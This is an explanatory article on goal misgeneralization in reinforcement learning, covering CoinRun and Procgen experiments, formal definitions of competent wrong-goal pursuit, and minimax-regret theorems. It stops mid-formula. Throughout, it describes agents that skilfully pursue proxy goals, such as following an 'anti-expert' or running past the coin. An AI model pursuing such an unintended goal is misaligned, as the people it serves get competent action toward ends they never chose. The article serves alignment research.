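# How often reinforcement-learning agents stay competent when generated levels change

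## Failing at the task and pursuing the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the current frame of a video game, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action from an observation, and is now almost always a neural network. The reward is a number that the designers assign to events they want, for instance ten points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until the agent succeeds, dies or runs out of time.

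During training, an agent plays a very large number of episodes and its network is adjusted along the way. Much of the research on computer-generated game levels uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which has two parts. The "critic" predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation, and the "actor" is the policy itself. PPO makes an action more likely when it turned out better than the critic predicted and less likely when it turned out worse, and it limits how much the policy can change in a single update. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before reward, but nobody writes a goal into the network, and several different goals may fit that behaviour equally well.

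### Levels and held-out levels

Researchers long tended to test game-playing agents in the same environments they had used for training. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) objected that such tests reveal little about how an agent copes with anything new, since agents that have mastered ten levels of a video game often fail badly on the eleventh. They therefore built CoinRun, a platform game that uses procedural generation, in which an algorithm makes each level from a random number. The character starts at the far left, a coin lies at the far right, and touching any obstacle in between is fatal. The coin is the only source of reward. An episode ends when the agent takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

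With about four billion possible levels, the researchers could train an agent on a fixed set and then test it on held-out levels, which it had never met. The average score on the training levels minus the average on the held-out ones is the generalization gap. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to the sixteen games of the Procgen suite and put their scores on a common scale, the normalized return:

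R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Here R is the agent's average reward per episode, and R_min and R_max are fixed reference scores chosen so that the result nearly always falls between 0 and 1.

Such scores measure how much reward an agent collected, but not why it missed the rest. In CoinRun, an agent that dies at the first obstacle scores zero, and so does one that clears every obstacle and reaches the far wall without the coin.

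### Three outcomes

When the levels change, an agent may still reach the intended goal. It may instead stop acting effectively and get stuck, die or wander about, which is called a capability failure. Or it may stay skilful but pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded, which is called goal misgeneralization.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a single agent that shows both failures. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It receives a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting an incorrect one. During training, an expert bot often walks the correct route, and the agent learns to follow it closely, so it usually visits the spheres in the correct order on the first try.

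The researchers then flipped the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. In a separate test, they left the view alone and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot past the obstacles as ably as it had followed the expert, and was penalized repeatedly. The designers had hoped it would stop following the bot after the first penalty and explore, which it had the information to do because its observations include its past reward.

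Doing nothing, or acting at random, would usually have earned 0 or 1 in that world. Following the anti-expert earned a large negative score, so the competent failure was worse. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give the general reason in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable agent poses only a risk of accidents. Their argument is about how bad a failure can get, and the two zeros in CoinRun show that a competent failure is not always worse.

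### Where the distinction came from

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) traces the distinction between these two kinds of failure to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In 2018, before the experiments, he separated "benign" failures, where an agent does not behave capably in a novel situation, from "malign" ones, where it behaves capably in pursuit of an unintended objective.

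A year later, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave a toy example in which an agent is rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door happens to be red. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same behaviour. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might reliably go to the blue door or just as reliably go to the red objects. A footnote adds a third possibility, that the agent might fail to generalize at all. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with "mesa-optimizers", trained models that themselves search for actions scoring well on some internal objective. They thought the systems of 2019 were too simple to show the problem in a dangerous form.

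Vladimir Mikulik, one of the five, made the same distinction in a short note of August 2019, *2-D Robustness*. Researchers usually treat robustness as one quantity, the degree to which a system keeps working in new conditions. Mikulik proposed two axes, roughly capabilities and alignment. He argued that more robust capabilities are good only if the goal is equally robust, and that for some systems people might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong goal. He conceded that there was no obvious way to measure the two axes.

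The terms then changed twice. Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (November 2020) distinguished capability robustness, meaning that an agent performs well by the objective its behaviour appears to serve, from objective robustness, meaning that this apparent objective matches the one used in training. Langosco and colleagues first published their experiments under the heading of objective robustness in 2021, then adopted Rohin Shah's proposed term, "goal misgeneralization", for the 2022 version. The new term was less closely tied to mesa-optimization, since Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both hold that the failure can occur in a model that performs no internal search.

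Some readers doubted that failing at the task can be neatly separated from pursuing the wrong goal, because any behaviour is optimal for some goal if the goal is described oddly enough. A robot that drives into a wall, for example, perfectly achieves the goal of driving into that wall. Hubinger and colleagues had remarked that even a bottle cap has an objective in this sense, namely to behave like a bottle cap. In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, one commenter replied with an example from robotics. Robots that plan by search often do poorly in new settings because the search problem is too hard for them, and the commenter found it more natural to call this incompetence than to say the robot has a strange goal. The commenter also thought that people can often distinguish the two failures in practice, for example by checking whether a little further training fixes the behaviour.

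A commenter on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* raised a different doubt, expecting performance to rise smoothly with computing power, data and model size, with no clear divide between the two sorts of robustness. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies agents that set themselves targets and plan towards them, accepts the split as a sensible description of behaviour but points to an internal fault that contributes to both failures. An agent that misjudges which targets it can reach will both choose bad targets and handle them badly. The categories are therefore best read as descriptions of an agent's behaviour, which need not correspond to two separate defects inside it.

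### What to count

Goal misgeneralization can be common only if agents often stay competent when their environment changes. Langosco and colleagues say this requires a training environment varied enough to teach robust capabilities, since agents otherwise tend to memorize action sequences that fail under any change. The early papers were imprecise about how often agents stay competent. The 2021 version of the Langosco paper states, without giving a count, that an agent in changed conditions usually either performs well or fails to take useful actions, and it presents competent pursuit of another goal as a third possibility.

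Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so the examples reveal little about how likely it is. They ask for systematic estimates, such as the fraction of features held fixed in training that lead to goal misgeneralization when varied at test time. Such estimates bear on what researchers should work on. A commenter under *2-D Robustness* expected capability failures to fade as models grow and alignment failures to get worse. If that is right, finding that small agents rarely pursue the wrong goal competently is little reassurance about large ones, and a high rate of incompetence may be only a temporary protection.

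However, a count needs a denominator, and researchers use two different ones. As an invented example, suppose researchers run three agents through 1,000 test episodes each and sort every episode into one of the three outcomes.

| Invented agent | Intended goal reached | Capability failure | Wrong goal, pursued competently | Competence survives (share of all episodes) | Competent share of failures |
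|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 240 | 60 | 76% | 20% |
| B | 940 | 10 | 50 | 99% | 83% |
| C | 100 | 720 | 180 | 28% | 20% |

Agent A succeeded in 700 of 1,000 episodes and failed in 300, but it acted competently in 60 of those failures. It therefore stayed competent in 760 of the 1,000 episodes, counting both the successes and the competent failures. The share of failures that were competent is 60 out of 300, which excludes the successes.

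How often an agent stays competent and what share of its failures are competent can vary independently. One in five failures is competent for both agents A and C, although A stays competent in 76% of its episodes and C in only 28%. Agent B has fewer competent failures than A, 50 against 60, yet they make up 83% of its failures because it rarely fails in any other way. B therefore looks the most worrying of the three in the last column, but C has the most wrong-goal episodes. "Most failures are competent" can be true of an agent with very few competent failures, and it doesn't show whether competence usually survives.

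An episode can also count as a success when the agent reaches the intended goal without pursuing it. For example, an agent that only runs to the right will collect any coin in its path. How often this goes unnoticed depends on which test levels the researchers choose.

### Three kinds of shift

The mildest change is to new levels from the same generator. In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues draw training and test levels from the same distribution, so the test levels are new only in that the agent has not seen them before. The coin is at the far right of every level. An agent that heads for the coin therefore behaves like one that heads for the end of the level, and researchers will record both as successful. Low scores on such a test suggest a failure of capability, but high scores don't show which goal the agent has learned.

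Researchers can also make the test levels harder than the training levels, or make them look different. Cobbe and colleagues cite two earlier examples. Packer and colleagues trained and tested agents on different ranges of an environment's internal parameters, and Justesen and colleagues varied the difficulty setting between training and test. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual terms for such tests. Testing on settings inside the training range measures interpolation, and testing on settings outside it measures extrapolation. An environment with several parameters allows both at once. The upside-down view in the sphere experiment also changed the appearance of the levels, which made perception harder for the agent but didn't change how it earned reward.

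The remaining possibility is to separate the reward from its usual cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is then a proxy goal, meaning that during training it calls for nearly the same behaviour as "go to the cheese". A maze with the cheese somewhere else is a distinguishing level, because an agent that goes to the corner will do badly on the intended goal. The danger arises when such levels are rare in training and common afterwards. Langosco and colleagues created this situation in CoinRun by moving the coin, and their agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

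The measured rate of goal misgeneralization depends on the proportion of test levels where pursuing the wrong goal leads to different behavior than pursuing the intended one. A test set full of such levels can reveal a wrong goal that ordinary held-out levels would never expose, but the resulting percentage does not estimate how often that goal would cause problems elsewhere.

Different kinds of shift can also occur together, as in the maze with the red doors. Painting the doors blue changes how the level looks, and adding red objects separates the reward from its cue. If the researchers only painted the doors, an agent that had learned to seek red things would have nothing to seek. It would probably wander, and an observer would record a capability failure even though the agent had learned the wrong goal.

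## Formal definitions and what theory predicts

An agent that fails in a changed level may have lost its skill, or it may be pursuing something the level no longer contains. Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish the two from behaviour alone. Under their Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the changed environment and if pursuing some goal explains its behaviour there better than a set of fixed reactions would.

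### Goal-seekers and devices

The comparison between goals and reactions is older than the term "goal misgeneralization". In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) based it on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people explain some systems mechanically and others by their aims. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone better than the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground. For a neural network that plays Go well, the mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. Orseau and colleagues would call the stone a device and the Go player an agent. Since every program trained by reinforcement learning is an agent in the usual sense, "goal-seeker" is a clearer name for what they mean.

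The calculation starts from a trajectory τ, the record of where the agent went and which moves it made. The researchers list the goals it might have had and give each goal R a prior weight η(R), which expresses how plausible that goal seemed before they watched. For each goal they work out p(τ | R), the probability that a system pursuing R would have produced exactly this trajectory. The weighted sum is the agent mixture:

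p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

A device d is a rule that turns the current observation directly into a move, perhaps with some randomness. Weighting all such rules in the same way gives the device mixture:

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Goal misgeneralization requires low reward and p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ), on average over the trajectories that the policy produces in the changed environment. If reward is low and p_device(τ) is higher on average, the failure is one of capability. The same sums also show which goal the policy seems to have, because the probability of R given τ is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R).

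No real agent moves perfectly, so p(τ | R) has to allow for mistakes. In their test, Langosco and colleagues assume that a goal-seeker makes a best available move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and they average over every ε between 0 and 1. Suppose, for example, that a mouse in a maze makes ten moves, each the only best move towards one square. If that square is its goal, the average probability of those moves is the integral of (1 − ε)^10 from 0 to 1, which is 1/11. If 400 squares are equally plausible goals, this one adds 1/4,400 to the agent mixture. A mouse choosing at random among four directions would make the same ten moves about once in a million tries.

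The prior weights also partly address the objection that any behaviour is optimal for some oddly described goal. A goal such as "drive into that wall" gets almost no weight if it is one of millions of equally odd goals. The method also considers whether a device could explain the same behaviour. Orseau and colleagues tested it on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle followed the walls, the rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" explained its path much better than treating any of the balloons as its goal.

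In the same set of trials, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and the method still classified it as a goal-seeker. The method therefore detects goal-directed behaviour, which is a little different from skilful behaviour. An agent that got through many mazes by following the walls could fail the test.

### The gridworld check

To test whether Definition 2.1 classifies failures correctly, Langosco and colleagues computed both mixtures for four kinds of scripted trajectory in a 20-by-20 grid, where every accessible square was a possible goal. In the table, a lower negative logarithm means a better explanation, and the last column is based on equal prior probabilities for the two explanations.

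| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of a goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Memorized route, started from an unfamiliar square | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

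The agent that goes to the wrong place is as clearly a goal-seeker as the one that always finds the goal, and can be distinguished from it only by its low reward. The first agent's path is several million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture, since the two logarithms differ by about 16.

The result for the capability failure is much less decisive. The script moved the agent at random for 50 steps, unless it crossed the memorized route, which it then followed to the end. Fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log-probability of 50 × ln 4, or about 69. The device mixture thus did no better than chance, and the agent mixture did slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a random walk of 100 steps. Both descriptions fitted the walk badly, and their method classified it as a device with probability 0.92. An aimless agent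 is classified as a device mainly because the agent mixture fits it even worse, so a poor fit to both mixtures may be a better sign of lost capability than the comparison between them.

This check covered only clean cases, in which the wrong-goal paths were perfect shortest routes, the capability failures were almost pure noise, and none of the paths came from a trained network. It didn't include harder cases to classify, such as an agent that heads confidently for the old location and gets stuck halfway. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments. p(τ | R) could be defined by training a new agent on every candidate goal and observing its behaviour, but they call this intractable in practice. For their game experiments, they instead proposed a likely proxy goal and showed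 that the agent's behaviour fitted it.

Definition 2.1 leaves two smaller gaps for anyone counting failures. It averages over trajectories and so classifies each policy as a whole, which means that an agent that runs to the wrong place in some episodes and freezes in others has to be scored episode by episode. It also doesn't specify how low "low reward" is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to the common practice of measuring performance only against the best possible, since an agent can fall short of that and still do good. They propose comparing it with the value if nobody deploys an agent. To measure the degree of harm, they add a second reference point, the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. By the no-agent standard, the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin does no harm, because it scores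 zero, as a level with no agent would. The agent that follows the anti-expert around the coloured spheres scores below the no-agent value.

### Two stricter definitions

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system, without using mixtures. A model is capable of a task in some setting if it needs little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal with no tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. They call their definition of capability provisional.

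Shah and colleagues also require that the model could have done what its designers wanted. They point out that Definition 2.1 lacks this condition, and they would class the failure of a model without that ability as a capability failure. Their test resembles the further-training check suggested in *2-D Robustness*, and it takes a lot of work because someone has to tune the agent again in the test setting before classifying its failures.

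A 2026 restatement sets the bar for competence higher still. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, and they need a definition of goal misgeneralization along the way. In their version an agent misgeneralizes if it meets two conditions:

1. On every training distribution, its policy is optimal for the training objective U.
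2. On the new distributions, its policy is optimal for some other objective Ũ and very suboptimal for U.

"Optimal" works as a condition in a proof, but it would be too strict as a rule for counting. An agent that reaches the far wall in 95% of levels when it could have reached it in all of them is not optimal for "reach the wall", so it would be excluded. "Very suboptimal" also has no numerical threshold.

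The same failure can be classified differently depending on the definition. An agent trained in one maze, with the starting square and the cheese always in the same place, may memorize a single route. If researchers then move only the cheese, the agent walks the old route without a mistake and arrives at an empty square. This should count as goal misgeneralization under Definition 2.1, because the agent gets zero reward and its path is of the kind that the gridworld check classed as goal-seeking. It would also count under Friedl and colleagues' definition, because the route is optimal for reaching the old square. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is probably a capability failure, since an agent that never learned to navigate would need a lot of training to find the cheese anywhere else.

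### Are the two preconditions necessary?

Langosco and colleagues propose that goal misgeneralization requires both varied training and a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but diverges from it in the test environment. They call these conditions necessary but not sufficient.

The memorizing agent is a counterexample to the claim about variety, at least under their own definition. It trained with no variety and kept its skill because the change left its route intact. In the gridworld check, the memorized route failed because the researchers moved the starting square. How much variety an agent needs therefore depends on how much the change disturbs the skills it relies on. Under the stricter definition of Shah and colleagues, the memorizer no longer qualifies, and the claim looks more plausible.

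Even then, the variety need not come from training on the task itself. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues in which it evaluates an expression after asking the user for the unknown values. Every expression had exactly two unknowns. The model handled one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. It behaved as though it had to ask at least one question before replying. The ten examples hardly varied, so the model's grasp of arithmetic and dialogue must have come largely from its earlier training on text. A safer condition is that the agent must have skills that survive the change, wherever it got them.

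The condition about proxies holds almost automatically. If an agent did well in training and then competently pursues something unrewarded, that goal must have correlated with reward during training. Moreover, a "proxy" can be any reward function, including one that equals the intended one in every training level and is quite different elsewhere. The condition rules something out only if the proxy has to be reasonably simple, and neither of the two conditions specifies how simple.

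The correlation does not have to be perfect, either. In a gridworld built by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed the monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples as a result. Training contained the information needed to tell the goals apart, since the agent received reward for apples and never for shields, but a policy that overvalued shields still did well enough during training.

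Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions weak, since almost every real problem calls for varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. They think the inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm, meaning the kinds of solution these tend to find first, determines whether the failure occurs. They expect agents to prefer proxies that rest on simpler features or that yield reward more often than the intended goal. These are reasons to look for the failure in many places, but they don't predict how often it occurs.

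### When distinguishing levels are rare in training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned the idea of a proxy that "comes apart" into a statement about levels. Write R for the intended goal, R̃ for the proxy goal and V^R(π; θ) for the average return, measured by R, that policy π earns in level θ. Later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones, so a shorter route is better. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

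argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ)

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a return on the intended goal that is more than C below the best possible. In the maze with the mouse, a level with the cheese in the top-left corner is non-distinguishing, because the quickest way to the corner is also the quickest way to the cheese. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

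Whether a level is distinguishing depends only on whether pursuing the proxy can hurt the intended goal, because that determines whether training in the level can discourage the proxy. One bad proxy-seeking policy is enough, even though another might pick up the cheese on its way to the corner. If walls cut the corner off from the mouse, every policy is equally good at "go to the corner", including one that wanders about. That level counts as distinguishing, although a corner-seeking mouse in it may look merely incompetent.

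Training and deployment then differ in how common such levels are. A share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are mainly interested in α close to zero and β close to one.

### Theorem 1

Training with domain randomization, where levels come from one fixed random distribution, aims for the highest average return over that distribution. Since training never runs for ever, the theory allows it to stop at any policy within a tolerance ε of the best average. Write Λ_train and Λ_deploy for the two distributions of levels, and V^R(π; Λ) for the average return over a distribution Λ. Theorem 1 assumes returns between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, there exists a policy π with three properties:

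- V^R(π; Λ_train) ≥ max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_train) − ε
- π maximizes V^R̃(·; Λ_deploy)
- V^R(π; Λ_deploy) < max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_deploy) − βC

Some policy passes training, pursues the proxy optimally in deployment, and loses more than βC of the return its designers wanted. The proof constructs a policy that follows the proxy in every level and, in distinguishing levels, does so in a way that hurts the intended goal. In training, this policy loses at most the whole return in a share α of levels, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of levels.

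In this example, 1% of training levels are distinguishing (α = 0.01) and the tolerance is 2% (ε = 0.02). To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the best return in every maze is 1, a mouse that misses the cheese gets 0, and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing. The table compares three invented policies.

| Invented policy | Average return in training | Average return in deployment | Largest regret in any level |
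|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always goes to the corner | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Finds cheese in the corner, freezes if it is elsewhere | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |

A policy is acceptable if it averages at least 0.98 in training, so all three policies pass. Theorem 1 describes the corner-seeking mouse. The mouse that freezes has exactly the same scores, but its failure is one of capability. With a tolerance of 2%, a policy can do anything in levels that make up 1% of training. The theorem proves that the permitted outcomes include competent pursuit of the wrong goal, but they also include incompetence.

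Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they characterize the possibility of goal misgeneralization and do not model inductive bias. Their theorem therefore doesn't give a probability, which would depend on which of the acceptable policies training tends to find. Predicting that an agent will learn "go to the corner everywhere" rather than "freeze when the cheese is elsewhere" takes a further assumption, which is plausible, that the first rule is simpler and networks favour simple rules. Because the theorem doesn't include this assumption, they test trained agents in gridworld experiments.

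A wrong goal can also survive training when α exceeds ε. The condition α ≤ ε guarantees that a bad policy passes training even if the mouse loses everything in distinguishing levels. If the mouse loses only 0.3 in those levels by chasing the proxy, then with 5% distinguishing levels in training it loses 0.015 on average, which is within a tolerance of 0.02. When α is smaller than ε, the theorem doesn't make a wrong goal inevitable.

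Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result (Lemma 1) for training that cannot distinguish two goals at all. If U and Ũ have the same optimal policies throughout training but diverge substantially elsewhere, training "may output" an agent that pursues Ũ there. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere and is therefore also optimal for U in training. The lemma assumes that training may produce any agent that is optimal on the training distributions, so it too does not establish which one a real algorithm would produce.

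### Minimax regret

The average return lets the corner-seeking mouse through because its failures are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore study a different objective, based on regret, the gap between the best achievable return in a level and the return the agent gets:

G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ)

Under the minimax-regret objective, an adversary chooses whichever distribution of levels gives the policy the most regret, and training looks for the policy whose worst case is smallest. Theorem 2 states that every policy π within ε of the optimum for this objective satisfies

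V^R(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε

for any deployment distribution over the same set of levels. The proof relies on the assumption that the policy can see which level it is in. Some policy is then optimal in every level at once, and its regret is zero everywhere. A policy within ε of that ideal has regret of at most ε on whatever distribution the adversary picks, and the deployment distribution is one of those.

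In the worked case, the adversary would move the cheese out of the corner every time. The corner-seeking mouse would have a regret of 1, far above the tolerance of 0.02, so it fails the objective. The mouse that freezes fails for the same reason. Any policy that passes averages at least 0.98 in deployment. Theorem 2 therefore guarantees against low returns, whether they come from a wrong goal or a lack of skill.

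A 2% tolerance is much harder to meet in training under minimax regret than under the average-return objective. An agent judged on average return could fail completely in one level out of fifty, whereas minimax regret allows it to lose no more than 0.02 in any level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that a policy within ε of the best return on every possible distribution must be within ε of the minimax-regret optimum. Any method that protects against all changes within a set of levels must therefore meet that standard, and the existing methods they tested in gridworlds did not always do so.

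Some of the assumptions can be relaxed, but the guarantee becomes weaker. If the adversary finds levels whose regret is only within η of the maximum, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. Hidden information can weaken it more. Suppose two mazes look identical, the cheese is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the mouse gets a single try. No policy can bring its worst-case regret below 0.5. Training then provides no incentive to reduce regret below 0.5 in other levels, even where the mouse can see everything it needs. If deployment consists of those easier levels, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall rises from 0.02 to 0.52.

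Two further assumptions are that the designers have a reward signal that stays correct in distinguishing levels, and that they can train in those levels once the adversary has found them. Distinguishing levels are the unusual cases where a hand-written reward is most likely to be wrong. If every level available before deployment has the cheese in the corner, the corner-seeking mouse has no regret in any of them, so minimax-regret training does not rule it out.

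## Unseen levels from the training generator

Most studies that test whether agents stay competent after a change use the mildest kind of shift, new levels from the training generator. Lower scores on these levels mostly reflect a lack of skill, the extent of which depends heavily on how many levels the agent trained on.

### CoinRun in 2018

In the CoinRun study, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus one agent on an unlimited supply, and repeated the experiment five times with new sets. They tried two networks, the small three-layer Nature-CNN and the deeper IMPALA-CNN. They trained every agent for 256 million time steps, then measured its score over 10,000 episodes without further training. The coin is the only reward, so each score is the percentage of levels solved.

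| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training levels | Nature-CNN, unseen levels | IMPALA-CNN, training levels | IMPALA-CNN, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but failed a third of the new ones. IMPALA-CNN needed about 4,000 training levels to bring the gap between training and new levels below two percentage points. An agent with an unlimited supply trained on about two million different levels and did equally well on levels it had never seen.

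Cobbe and colleagues repeated the test in two harder games. In RandomMazes, the agent sees only a 9-by-9 patch around itself in mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares. After training on 1,000 mazes, the agent solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap disappeared only with 128,000 training mazes. CoinRun-Platforms scatters several coins at random over a larger level, and gives one point per coin and nine more for collecting them all. Agents trained on 100 of these levels averaged 14.0 points on them and 2.2 on new ones. Agents trained on 409,600 levels averaged 15.2 on both.

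Coins in the platform game have no fixed place, so an agent cannot do well by running to the right. A high score on unseen platform levels is therefore better evidence that the agent seeks coins than a high score in CoinRun.

### Sixteen games

The Procgen suite let researchers check whether CoinRun was typical. It includes Maze, in which a mouse looks for cheese, and Heist, in which the player collects coloured keys to open the locks around a gem. In Miner, the player digs for diamonds under falling boulders. In BigFish, a small fish grows by eating smaller ones. Every game gives the agent a 64-by-64-pixel image and the same 15 actions. The generator varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when enemies appear. The Procgen version of CoinRun is harder because it no longer shows the character's speed on the screen, so its scores are not comparable with those from 2018.

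In the standard test that Cobbe and colleagues set out in the Procgen paper, an agent trains with PPO on the hard setting for 200 million steps on 500 levels, then plays levels from the full distribution. For researchers with less computing power, they recommend the easy setting, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps. They believe that more than 99% of levels in each game can be solved, so impossible levels explain few failures.

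In the normalized return, the upper reference score, R_max, is the highest possible score where that is easy to work out. For StarPilot, a shooting game, and FruitBot, in which a robot collects fruit, it is the score PPO reached after eight billion steps. The lower reference score, R_min, comes from an agent trained with its observations masked out, so it shows how much reward a policy can collect without seeing anything. In CoinRun, R_min is 5 and a coin is worth 10, so the blind agent collects the coin in about half of all levels, presumably by running right and jumping. In the maze game, where the agent is a mouse looking for cheese, the blind agent also succeeds in about half of the mazes on the easy setting.

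Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels in each game. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, training scores also rose once the set was large enough, which is unusual because larger training sets are normally harder to fit in other kinds of machine learning. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the range of difficulty among the levels, which acts as an unplanned curriculum. The same pattern had already appeared in the platform game, where the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600.

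The standard test trains agents on 500 levels because generalization begins to appear at around that number. PPO agents still overfitted badly in most games. In some others, the gap between scores on training and unseen levels was small only because the agents played poorly on both, so a small gap does not show that an agent is competent.

Network size mattered too. Nature-CNN, which had reached 90% in the original CoinRun, almost completely failed to train on Procgen's hard setting. Versions of IMPALA-CNN with two or four times as many channels per layer learned faster and did better on unseen levels.

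### A fixed sequence of levels

Cobbe and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the agents looked much more skilful than they were. They used the easy setting and put the levels in a fixed order. Each episode began on level one, the agent moved on whenever it completed a level, and any failure ended the episode. This is roughly how researchers train agents on old Atari games, where the same screens appear in the same order.

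In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels and appeared to make steady progress. Cobbe and colleagues then randomized the order of the levels and kept everything else the same. The agents' scores collapsed, and the researchers concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

The agents could clear several levels in a row, but they lost this ability when the order of the levels changed. This is less surprising given how they were trained. They started every episode on the first level and rarely got past the twentieth, so they effectively trained on only about twenty levels, and mostly on the earliest. Even so, the result suggests that clearing several levels in a row is not enough evidence of the kind of robust ability that an agent could use to pursue a wrong goal.

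### Why agents fail on levels of a familiar kind

Memorization is part of the explanation. Procgen games respond to the same actions in the same way every time, so an agent that sees the same hundred levels repeatedly can learn which button to press at each screen without learning what the obstacles do.

In the 2018 CoinRun study, Cobbe and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting on a set of 500 levels, such as penalizing large weights and covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles. These helped, but it helped more to add randomness, either by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones or by giving PPO a larger bonus for keeping its choices varied. A plausible reason is that one random action disrupts a memorized sequence, so the agent earns more reward if it can recover from unfamiliar positions.

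Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, traces memorization to the start of training, when the values the network must learn to predict have little structure. As a remedy, Lyle suggests distillation, or training a second network to copy the finished agent.

Besides memorizing the training levels, an agent can fail on new levels because it learned a strategy that was sensible in training but is wrong for them. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, illustrate this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. Reading the map always works in the training zoos, so training favours it. In a new zoo the robot may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows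 would work better.

The map shows exactly where the otters are, so in the usual sense the robot can observe everything it needs. What it lacks is knowledge of how to read this particular map. Ghosh and colleagues show that such ignorance has the same effect as hidden information. Let D stand for everything the training levels revealed, and let M be one complete description of how all levels work that is consistent with D. The expected return of a policy π on new levels is then

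J(π) = E_{M ~ P(M | D)} [ J_M(π) ]

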